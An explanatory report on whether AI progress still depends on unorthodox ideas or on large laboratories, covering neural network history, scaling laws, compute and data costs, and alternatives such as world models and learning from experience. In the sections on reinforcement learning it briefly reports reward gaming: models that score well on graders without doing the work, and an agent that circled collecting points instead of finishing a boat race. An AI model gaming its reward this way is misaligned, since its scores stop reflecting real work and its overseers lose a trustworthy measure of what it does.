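# Does AI progress still need unorthodox ideas, or has it become the work of large organisations?

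## What the question asks

Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. People use them to write, to program and to carry out longer tasks on a computer. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, spend billions of dollars training the most capable ones. These models are neural networks, a method that most AI researchers had given up on by the early 1970s and that remained a minority interest for most of the next forty years.

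Some people in the field think progress now comes from engineering, accumulated skill and spending, which only large organisations can supply. Others expect the next big step to come from an idea that most of the field is ignoring, as it once ignored neural networks.

### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Numbers called parameters set how strongly each unit affects the next, and large language models have hundreds of billions of them. The standard procedure for adjusting the parameters, which is called training, is backpropagation. A program compares the network's output with the correct output, then works backwards from the last layer to the first, changing each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

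In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers gather text from the web, books and other sources, and train the network to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and a score for each answer determines how the parameters change. At first people supplied the scores, but developers increasingly use tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the online publication Transformer, credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, though most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining.

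Before the final training run, developers make many smaller ones to test changes to the network's design, the mix of data and the training settings. They then use the changes that work in the final run. All of these runs take compute, the amount of calculation used to train, test or run an AI system. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Compute figures for a released model usually cover only the final run and leave out the smaller runs that came before it.

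Developers can judge in advance what a bigger run will buy, because performance tends to improve with scale along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts performance from compute, model size and data. In a simple version with compute alone,

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the model's error in predicting text it did not see in training, C is the compute, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants that come from the fit. The form has an expensive consequence. If ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by a tenth, the next cut of a tenth takes ten times as much again. A scaling law also holds only for one way of building and training the model, and it does not predict which tasks a model with a lower error will be able to do.

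Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain as a function f(C). If a new method A′ trained with compute C/f(C) performs as well as an old method A trained with compute C, then f(C) is the gain at that scale.

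The paper's experiments compare the LSTM, an older network design that reads a text one word after another, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At 10^15 FLOP the gain was 6.3, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, so a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10^15 FLOP while using about 1.6 × 10^14. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP the gain was 26, and the matching transformer needed about 1.2 × 10^15. The transformer's advantage therefore grew roughly fourfold as compute rose thirtyfold. A method whose gain changes with compute is a scale-dependent improvement. When the gain grows, a test on a small machine understates the method's value at the frontier, among the most capable systems of the day.

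Researchers have extended the measure to enhancements made after pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) looks for a smaller model that, with the enhancement, outperforms a larger model without it, and calculates the gain from the difference in their training compute.

Effective compute is the compute spent multiplied by the gain in efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute accounts for a factor of 300,000, which leaves a factor of 25 for better methods. The term "algorithmic" is a little misleading because cleaner and better-chosen data also lower the compute a developer needs. Epoch AI's summary suggests that data may explain most of the measured progress.

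### From minority view to mainstream

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, publicly introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple images, such as letters, by adjusting the strength of its connections. The US Navy paid for much of the work. A rival school, symbolic AI, wanted computers to reason with symbols according to explicit rules. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a social history of the dispute between the two schools, reports that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money that the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency granted between 1964 and 1974.

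Two members of that circle, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved in a 1969 book that a simplified, single-layer perceptron could not compute "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Networks with more layers could, but nobody had a good way to train them. Rosenblatt died in 1971 and funders withdrew. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. Olazaran argues that evidence alone never settles such a dispute, and that afterwards the losing side finds it harder every year to get a hearing.

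Geoffrey Hinton started graduate work on neural networks in Edinburgh in 1972. In Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, he recalls that people thought he was "just completely crazy". Yann LeCun, who later worked in Hinton's laboratory, first came across him through a paper that used coded language to get around the taboo on neural networks. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers, and in 1989 LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Labs used it to read handwritten zip codes. Neural networks then fell out of favour again. Support-vector machines, a newer technique, worked very well on small datasets and had mathematical guarantees that neural networks lacked. According to Cardon and colleagues, from 1995 to 2007 conferences refused papers on neural networks, and only the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research gave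 dedicated backing to the group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

The majority had practical reasons to doubt neural networks, whatever part prejudice played. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only five laboratories in the world could get the networks to train. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, finds that neural networks could not consistently beat other methods until much more data and much faster chips arrived, both from outside AI.

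The data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University had begun in 2006 against conventional wisdom. The chips were graphics processors, which NVIDIA had made programmable for general use. In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student of Hinton's in Toronto, persuaded his fellow student Alex Krizhevsky to train a neural network on ImageNet, with Hinton as supervisor. Krizhevsky trained it on one computer with two NVIDIA cards, in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent a year adjusting and retraining it. The result, AlexNet, had about 60 million parameters. One researcher remembers that the best rivals in the 2012 ImageNet competition all had error rates near 27%, while AlexNet's was 17%.

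Little in AlexNet was new in principle. When Li asked LeCun whether such networks really differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, he answered, according to the same researcher, that they were exactly the same. A Swiss group had won four image contests in 2011 with DanNet, a network of the same family that also ran on graphics processors. Those contests used smaller datasets, and the wins did not change computer vision as AlexNet later did. Hsu writes that almost none of the field's leading papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards. Google bought the company that AlexNet's three developers had formed. In 2015, *Deep learning*, by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, described dramatic improvements in speech recognition, object recognition, drug discovery and genomics.

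A team at Google published the transformer in 2017. It can relate every word in a passage to every other word at once, which suits graphics processors. OpenAI then did more than Google to enlarge it, going from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

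### Unorthodox ideas and large organisations

AlexNet is the standard example for two different claims, that unorthodox ideas win and that small groups can win. An approach is unorthodox if most of the field's researchers and funding are committed to other approaches at the time. This definition does not depend on the size of the organisation, and both small and large organisations have pursued orthodox and unorthodox approaches.

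| | Small group | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Unorthodox approach** | AlexNet (2012): three people in Toronto bring neural networks to a field that hardly used them | V-JEPA 2: Meta trains a model to predict abstract summaries of what it observes, instead of words or pixels |
| **Orthodox approach** | VGGNet (2014): a University of Oxford group builds deeper networks of the AlexNet type and gets leading results on ImageNet | GPT-4 (2023): OpenAI trains a transformer with far more compute than its predecessors |

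An idea's row can change over time. Neural networks for images moved from the upper row to the lower in about two years. LeCun's time at Bell Labs, part of one of the largest companies in the United States, belongs in the upper right, so even in the lean decades the work was not done only by outsiders. The division between the columns is also unclear, now that new companies with unorthodox approaches have raised over a billion dollars each. A small team can also depend on other people's large efforts. Krizhevsky's bedroom computer used NVIDIA's software and images that thousands of paid workers had labelled.

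The neglect of neural networks before 2012 is evidence that a field can overlook a good idea. It is much weaker evidence that a small group could exploit the next overlooked idea, because that depends on what the work costs now.

### Where a lone researcher might matter

In this report, a lone-wolf breakthrough is a decisive advance by one person or a handful of people outside the large laboratories, the organisations able to pay for training and experiments at the frontier. They might have the idea, prove it at scale, or use it to build the leading system. These are separate achievements, and their costs differ much more than they used to.

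Having an idea can take few resources. Several people worked out backpropagation independently before the 1986 papers made it famous, including Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974, but neither changed the course of AI at the time. Proving an idea at scale means giving a demonstration large enough to convince sceptics. AlexNet did this in 2012 with two graphics cards, whereas DanNet had not. AlexNet was also the best image classifier in the world, so proving the idea meant building the leading system.

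That no longer holds for language models. Growth of 4.5 times a year over the twelve years after AlexNet amounts to an increase of about 70 million times. Researchers at Google developed the transformer with little compute by present standards, and OpenAI turned it into ChatGPT five years later.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog essay about how soon human-level AI might arrive, argues that the next handover would be faster. Most of those five years went into scaling up, which the large laboratories have already done. A laboratory willing to try a new approach could quickly give it enormous amounts of compute. The argument assumes that the new approach would run well on the machines the laboratories already own, and that one of the laboratories would recognise its promise. If both assumptions hold, an outsider might well have the decisive idea, and perhaps prove it,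 but a large laboratory would still build the leading system.

Three positions divide the debate:

- **Progress is cumulative.** Advances now come from engineering, accumulated skill, private know-how (techniques, data and practical skill that a developer does not publish) and ever larger spending on compute and data, so they belong to large organisations.
- **Progress needs an unorthodox idea.** The present approach will fall short, and the next step depends on something the large organisations are not seriously pursuing.
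- **A lone researcher could find it.** One person or a small group, without a frontier budget, could still make the decisive advance.

Someone can think that AI needs a new idea and still doubt that a lone researcher will supply it. Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

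## The case that progress is cumulative and belongs to large organisations

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours who writes about AI, thinks people overrate the role of intellectual breakthroughs in the field. He says much of the work is "more like engineering", in which developers do a lot more of the same and the models get better. In his account, the biggest cause of the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was applying far more compute to the same techniques.

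Todd counts teaching models to reason with reinforcement learning, which began to work in 2024, as a new approach. So in the strong form of this position, AI still needs new ideas, but they will come from large organisations, because those have the engineers, practised judgement, unpublished results and money, and because each of these makes it easier to get the others.

### The Bitter Lesson

Many people who hold this view start from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation far outperform methods built on human knowledge of a subject.

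His explanation is based on the falling price of computation. A researcher with a project to finish treats the available compute as fixed, which leaves adding knowledge of the subject as almost the only way to improve a program. The added knowledge helps immediately, but the gains later level off, and it makes the program more complicated and less able to use faster machines. A simpler program then overtakes it when those machines arrive.

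The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, though its programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later replaced their hand-designed features with neural networks. According to Sutton, search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more compute.

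Readers often go further than Sutton and infer that, if compute decides which methods win, whoever has the most compute should also win and be the one to find those methods. This inference needs separate support, which four mechanisms might provide.

### Engineering

A large training run spreads its calculations over many thousands of chips, which have to exchange results continually, so one faulty chip can stall the run or spoil its results. If each chip broke down once in five years on average, a cluster of 20,000 would have about eleven failures a day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* mentions leading models that took more than 100 days to train, which at that rate would mean over a thousand failures per run. Engineers need software that saves the state of the run, finds the fault and restarts quickly, and they learn most about the software's weaknesses by operating at full size.

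Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because many copies of the model have to attempt tasks and receive scores while training continues. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Epoch AI, 2026). One founder said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to train on recorded solutions instead, because reinforcement learning at very large scale is hard to get running.

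Engineering also includes making many small improvements, whose effects multiply. If one change cuts the compute a developer needs by 5%, thirty such changes cut it by nearly four-fifths. Few of these changes would justify a paper, but a company with hundreds of researchers can test them side by side and check that they still work in combination.

Measurements of past progress suggest that it came more from two big ideas and a great deal of compute than from hundreds of refinements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tested important innovations individually at small scale, and these accounted for less than a factor of ten. They estimate that the innovations they did not test add less than another factor of ten. According to Epoch AI's *The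 least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the gain at large scale came from two changes: the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and "Chinchilla rebalancing", a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training data. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind produced these two changes, so the history still favours large organisations.

Patient work may have mattered more in preparing data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, often written by other models and aimed at the tasks they care about. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, is not fully convinced that this change explains most of the measured progress, because some studies that try to exclude models trained on such text still find very fast progress.

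Even this work does not always require a large organisation. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this solely to pruning, deduplicating and curating the data. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), training Olmo 3 also involved distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, the small developer's result depended partly on another developer's large training run.

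### Accumulated skill

Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments but can still try only a fraction of the ideas their researchers propose. Researchers call the ability to choose well among these ideas "research taste". Some people are known for successful "yolo runs", in which they make many ambitious changes to a model at once, relying on intuition, while most researchers would test the changes one by one.

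Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) uses a hypothetical example to explain why a company cannot replace outstanding researchers with a larger number of less talented ones. A laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. An outstanding researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they arrive at the same two insights. The extra insight is worth more when experiments are scarcer.

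People develop this kind of judgement by watching many training runs succeed and fail, and they often cannot say exactly what they know. Someone outside the laboratories can read every published paper and still lack it, because getting that experience costs millions of dollars in compute.

Ho, who also wrote this essay, warns against taking the enormous salaries at the top of the field as proof that a few researchers are vastly better than the rest. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by only 0.12 seconds but got far more than a proportionate share of the attention. In AI, one researcher's contribution can reach almost a billion ChatGPT users, so a company will pay a great deal for a slight edge. Nobody has a good measure of researcher quality, and the available tests use small, isolated tasks that are not much like the work inside an AI lab.

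People also take their skill with them when they leave. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps the careers of about 60 leading figures across some 40 organisations and finds that this small network founded, staffed or led practically the whole commercial field. It traces nearly every important frontier model back through OpenAI, which had itself recruited heavily from Google Brain, Google's research group. A newcomer who has never worked in one of these places is at a real disadvantage, while a handful of people who have just left one are held back only when they need compute to put their judgement to use.

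### Private know-how

Large developers used to publish much of what they learned, but Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold the parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of several of their most expensive models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four came with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the AI Index.

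The movement of researchers into companies has the same effect. Akcigit, Chikis and other economists linked publication records to US Census employment data to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Those who moved to industry published less and patented more.

Companies also keep their failures private. If a company spends ten million dollars learning that a promising method stops working at scale, its staff will not try it again, but outsiders may spend years on it.

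Secrets get out, however. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and a skilled team can reconstruct a great deal from a few public hints. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of the design. It scored about 80% in a standard comparison, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers had their own, some of them trained with several times less compute. Even without the details, knowing that something works helps rivals decide where to put their effort.

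Ho does not think copying lets poorer developers catch up. Large laboratories read the academic literature too, so ideas travel in both directions. A rival that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. Judging by these examples, secrecy gives developers a lead of months. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the advance at the frontier to compute, so secrecy seems to matter less.

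### Rising costs

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By the end of 2025 it equalled roughly 1.7 million H100 chips, a widely used NVIDIA model. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. These estimates have wide margins, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. A laboratory with a million such chips could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

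OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That includes the cost of serving its users, which took about half of its compute in 2025. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for research and development alone. By contrast, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more.

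Data has become a large expense. Much of the money now goes to reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of a website or a collection of program code. Each task in an environment consists of an instruction and an automatic grader. Good graders take many attempts to build, because models find ways to score well without doing the work. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that sell environments and reports that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites.

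| Item | Approximate price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One reinforcement learning task | $200 to $2,000, rarely as much as $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Compute used in training on one task | $2,400 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Pay of a postdoctoral AI researcher, per year | $50,000 | Epoch AI |
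| Pay of a junior researcher at DeepSeek, per year | $100,000 to $200,000 | Epoch AI |
| Pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic, per year | $350,000 | Epoch AI |
| Pay of the most sought-after researchers, per year | over $30 million | Epoch AI |

The compute used on a task usually costs more than the task itself, so a developer that saves money by buying poor tasks wastes more on compute. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and now environments, has passed $1 billion in revenue. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A large organisation is probably better placed to do both.

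Staff costs have risen fastest for top researchers. Akcigit and colleagues find that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. As this gap has grown, researchers have moved into large, established firms.

Spending on this scale can sustain itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models bring in customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute. However, the barrier for new companies is raising capital more than owning hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies, and a new company with enough money could do the same.

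Ho concludes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that developers with a tenth of their rivals' compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, though a big algorithmic breakthrough could prove him wrong. His example is Anthropic, which in 2025 spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI put together. Ho sees no reason to expect poorer developers to innovate faster. A shortage of compute pushes them towards risky ideas that might save a lot of it, but richer laboratories can run more experiments and outbid them for researchers. Distillation helps poorer developers more than the shortage does, and he guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

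### Who builds the notable models

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. Universities produced one on their own and five in collaboration with industry. Allen and Taufer report that the same list contained no academic models in 2024. Google has had 191 models on the list since 2014, while Tsinghua and Stanford, the leading universities, have had 26 each.

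Researchers at Epoch AI choose the models by hand, using criteria such as record performance, historical importance and citations, so the list does not cover every model. It is also a better measure of who builds systems than of who has ideas. If a professor invents a method and Google uses it in a model, the model is listed under Google. The figure could therefore be 91.6% even if outsiders supplied half the ideas that companies used.

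### Why mature fields need teams

*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) gives a more general economic explanation for the decline of the solo inventor. Each new researcher has to learn the field from the beginning, and the field keeps growing. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves less of their lives for inventing, or they can specialise, which means they need colleagues to complete an invention. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did.

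Jones tested the idea on US patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, and the trend held in all 36 technical categories. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, although that figure comes from a non-random subset of inventors. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields. To measure how much knowledge lay behind a patent, Jones counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those had cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams and more specialised inventors.

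Jones's data are good evidence that one person can do less than before, but poor evidence that progress needs a large organisation, since teams averaging 2.33 people are still very small. The data also stop in 1999 and cover every kind of technology. The case for laboratories with thousands of staff also depends on the costs of compute and data, which have nothing to do with how much a person can learn.

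The burden of knowledge can also get lighter. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* points out that astronomers improved on Copernicus by replacing circular orbits with ellipses, which required none of the elaborate geometry of the older Earth-centred system. In AI, a newcomer to speech recognition once had to learn about phonemes and the vocal tract, and a computer vision researcher had to know a catalogue of hand-designed features, but learning methods made most of that unnecessary. Sutton and Jones are therefore hard to use in support of the same case, because Jones explains why accumulated knowledge gives established teams an advantage, while Sutton's examples are of specialists whose knowledge turned out to hinder them.

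### What the inference still needs

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton discusses which methods win but not who finds them. In his chess example, most specialists favoured the approach that lost. He expects breakthroughs to come from "an opposing approach based on scaling computation by search and learning", which sounds at least as encouraging to a dissenter as to a large company.

The cause he gives, the falling price of computation, helps everyone. A method that is too expensive for a student this year may be affordable in five. But the compute used for leading models is growing faster than its price is falling. Todd estimates that the best chips improve by about 35% a year, while compute for leading models grows more than fourfold. A researcher who bought the same number of new chips every year would therefore fall behind the frontier by a factor of about three annually, and could not run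 this year's decisive experiment even though last decade's had become cheap.

Epoch AI cites recent inventions as more direct evidence. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Ho grants in a footnote that finding these ideas may not have required much compute, but he still thinks it significant that they came from such companies. The same companies hired many of the best researchers, so it is unclear from these examples whether the compute or the people made the difference. If it was the people, a few of them might have done as well elsewhere.

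To conclude that only large organisations can find the next important methods, one would have to add four claims to Sutton's:

- Cheap experiments cannot identify the methods that will win at scale. If they can, an outsider could find such a method, even if a large laboratory was the first to make full use of it. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM lends this claim some support, though from experiments far below frontier scale.
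- An outsider with a promising result cannot get the compute to prove it. This is doubtful as a general rule, since chips are available for rent and investors have put over a billion dollars each into several new companies.
- The skill and unpublished results that guide good choices stay inside the large organisations. In practice they leave with every departing researcher, which helps former insiders much more than people who have never worked there.
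- The next advance will build on present methods, so that what the large organisations have learned keeps its value. None of the four mechanisms establishes this. They explain why the leaders are hard to catch on the road they are already on, and a better road elsewhere would make much of their experience worth less, though they would still own or rent most of the chips.

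## The case that progress still needs unorthodox ideas

Several researchers who helped to create current methods think the next advance will not build on them, which would make the large laboratories' experience less valuable. Yann LeCun thinks language models lack knowledge of the physical world. David Silver and Richard Sutton want systems that keep learning from what they do, and Ilya Sutskever thinks models are bad at applying what they have learned to new situations.

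Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has made the general argument the longest. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) points out that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding them. He adds that these laws are observed trends that could stop. His example is xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made elementary mistakes. He expected the new reasoning models to help mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. He thinks scaling may be part of the solution, but that reliable AI will probably need "genuinely new ideas".

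Few people still defend the pure scaling that Marcus attacks, in which a developer adds only compute and data. People now disagree about how far the next idea will depart from what the laboratories already do.

### World models

LeCun was among those who publicly ridiculed Marcus for writing in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. In 2025 LeCun told an interviewer that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI (quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

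Yann LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what people know about their surroundings. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), while self-driving systems need millions of labelled examples and simulated trials. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun argues a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He wants machines to acquire a world model, an internal model of how things work that lets them predict what will happen next and what their own actions would change.

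A developer could train a network to predict the next frames of a video pixel by pixel. Many pixels depend on details that nobody can predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, and the network would waste effort on them. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene instead. Training on video works as follows:

1. The program hides parts of a video clip.
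2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible parts into a set of numbers called a representation. A second encoder does the same for the complete clip.
3. Another network, the predictor, estimates the representation of the hidden parts from the representation of the visible ones.
4. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the estimate closer to the second encoder's result.

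Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, write the error to be minimised as

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖

where x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the complete clip, E and Ē are the two encoders, P is the predictor and Δ marks the hidden places. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. Because the formula never compares pixels, the encoder can drop the leaves and keep the path of a moving car.

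The same freedom creates a serious problem, which researchers call collapse. An encoder that gives the same output for every clip makes prediction trivially easy but learns nothing, as *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) explains. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues make Ē a slow-moving average of earlier versions of E and block the training step from adjusting Ē directly. Another remedy forces the numbers in a representation to vary between clips and to be as independent of each other as possible. *LeWorldModel* (2026) still describes existing JEPA methods as highly prone to collapse, four years after LeCun proposed the design.

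JEPA is one part of LeCun's plan. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts where that sequence would lead, and a cost module scores the result. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest expected cost, carries out the first action, and then repeats the process. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task. Stacked JEPAs would plan at several levels, so that one predicts that a cook will pour the batter and another predicts how the cook's hand will move.

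Meta has tested a simple version of this loop on robot arms. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that takes the robot's actions into account. To plan, the program predicts the results of many possible actions and compares them with a photograph of the goal. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arms could pick up and place objects without training for those tasks. The tasks were short, however. In three reaching tests, the gripper came within 4 cm of its target. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate steps as well as the goal.

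The encoder and the predictor are both transformers, and they improve with scale. More video, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution together raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%. LeCun's proposal is therefore unorthodox in what the network learns to predict, but it keeps many of the methods that the large laboratories already use.

Later work has been promising at small scale. *LeWorldModel* has only 15 million parameters, yet it performs competitively on simple control tasks and plans up to 48 times faster than systems based on large pretrained models. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that one kind of JEPA can recover the variables that govern a simulated world. Within the class of worlds they study, the full guarantee holds only if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution (a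 bell curve). The guarantee weakens gradually as the conditions fail, and real settings such as a kitchen or a street may not meet them. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), work from LeCun's own circle that spring showed that current models remain brittle.

It is also unclear whether language models lack a world model. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet its internal activity came to represent the board. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map contained impossible routes. Predicting text can evidently produce some knowledge of a world, but that knowledge can be wrong even when the predictions are good.

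### Learning from experience

Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo, which beat the world's top players at Go. In 2025 he and Sutton wrote a paper on what they call the "Era of Experience". They want AI to move from training on human knowledge to learning from its own actions, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. An agent would spend months or years trying things, observing the results and adjusting.

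Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017. It started with the rules of a game and no human examples, learned by playing against itself, and beat the strongest specialised programs. Large laboratories use reinforcement learning only after pretraining. Silver wants trial and error to produce the intelligence from the start, because he thinks human knowledge will limit a system built on it.

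Board games suit this method especially well because a computer can easily play millions of them and the rules determine who has won. Most work outside games has no such score, and a badly chosen score can be worse than none. *Transformer* describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents learned to drive boats in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Language models learn roughly what people want from pretraining on human text, but an agent trained from scratch would lack this information. Silver and Sutton need a source of rewards that works in ordinary life, which AlphaZero does not provide.

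Sutton also objects that today's models stop learning when training ends. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new overwrites what a network learned before, but Sutton calls this "totally curable". He thinks language models cover about a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts of power, but has not yet done so.

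Sutton's position may surprise readers of *The Bitter Lesson*, since language models look like the lesson's greatest success. They use more computation than any earlier method, but they also depend heavily on human knowledge, which comes from their training data instead of hand-written rules. Sutton takes this dependence as a sign that a method with less human input will eventually overtake them. His historical examples don't show how long that would take, or whether starting from human text is a handicap at all.

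### Generalisation and symbols

Sutskever spoke of a return to the "age of research" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said that models generalise far worse than people, meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another practises for 100 hours, does well and goes on to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are an even more extreme version of the first student, which would explain why they can do brilliantly on tests and still repeat simple errors in real work. He declined to describe his remedy in detail, so outsiders cannot judge it. He still expects research to involve "big computers", and is not predicting a return to work by individuals with few resources.

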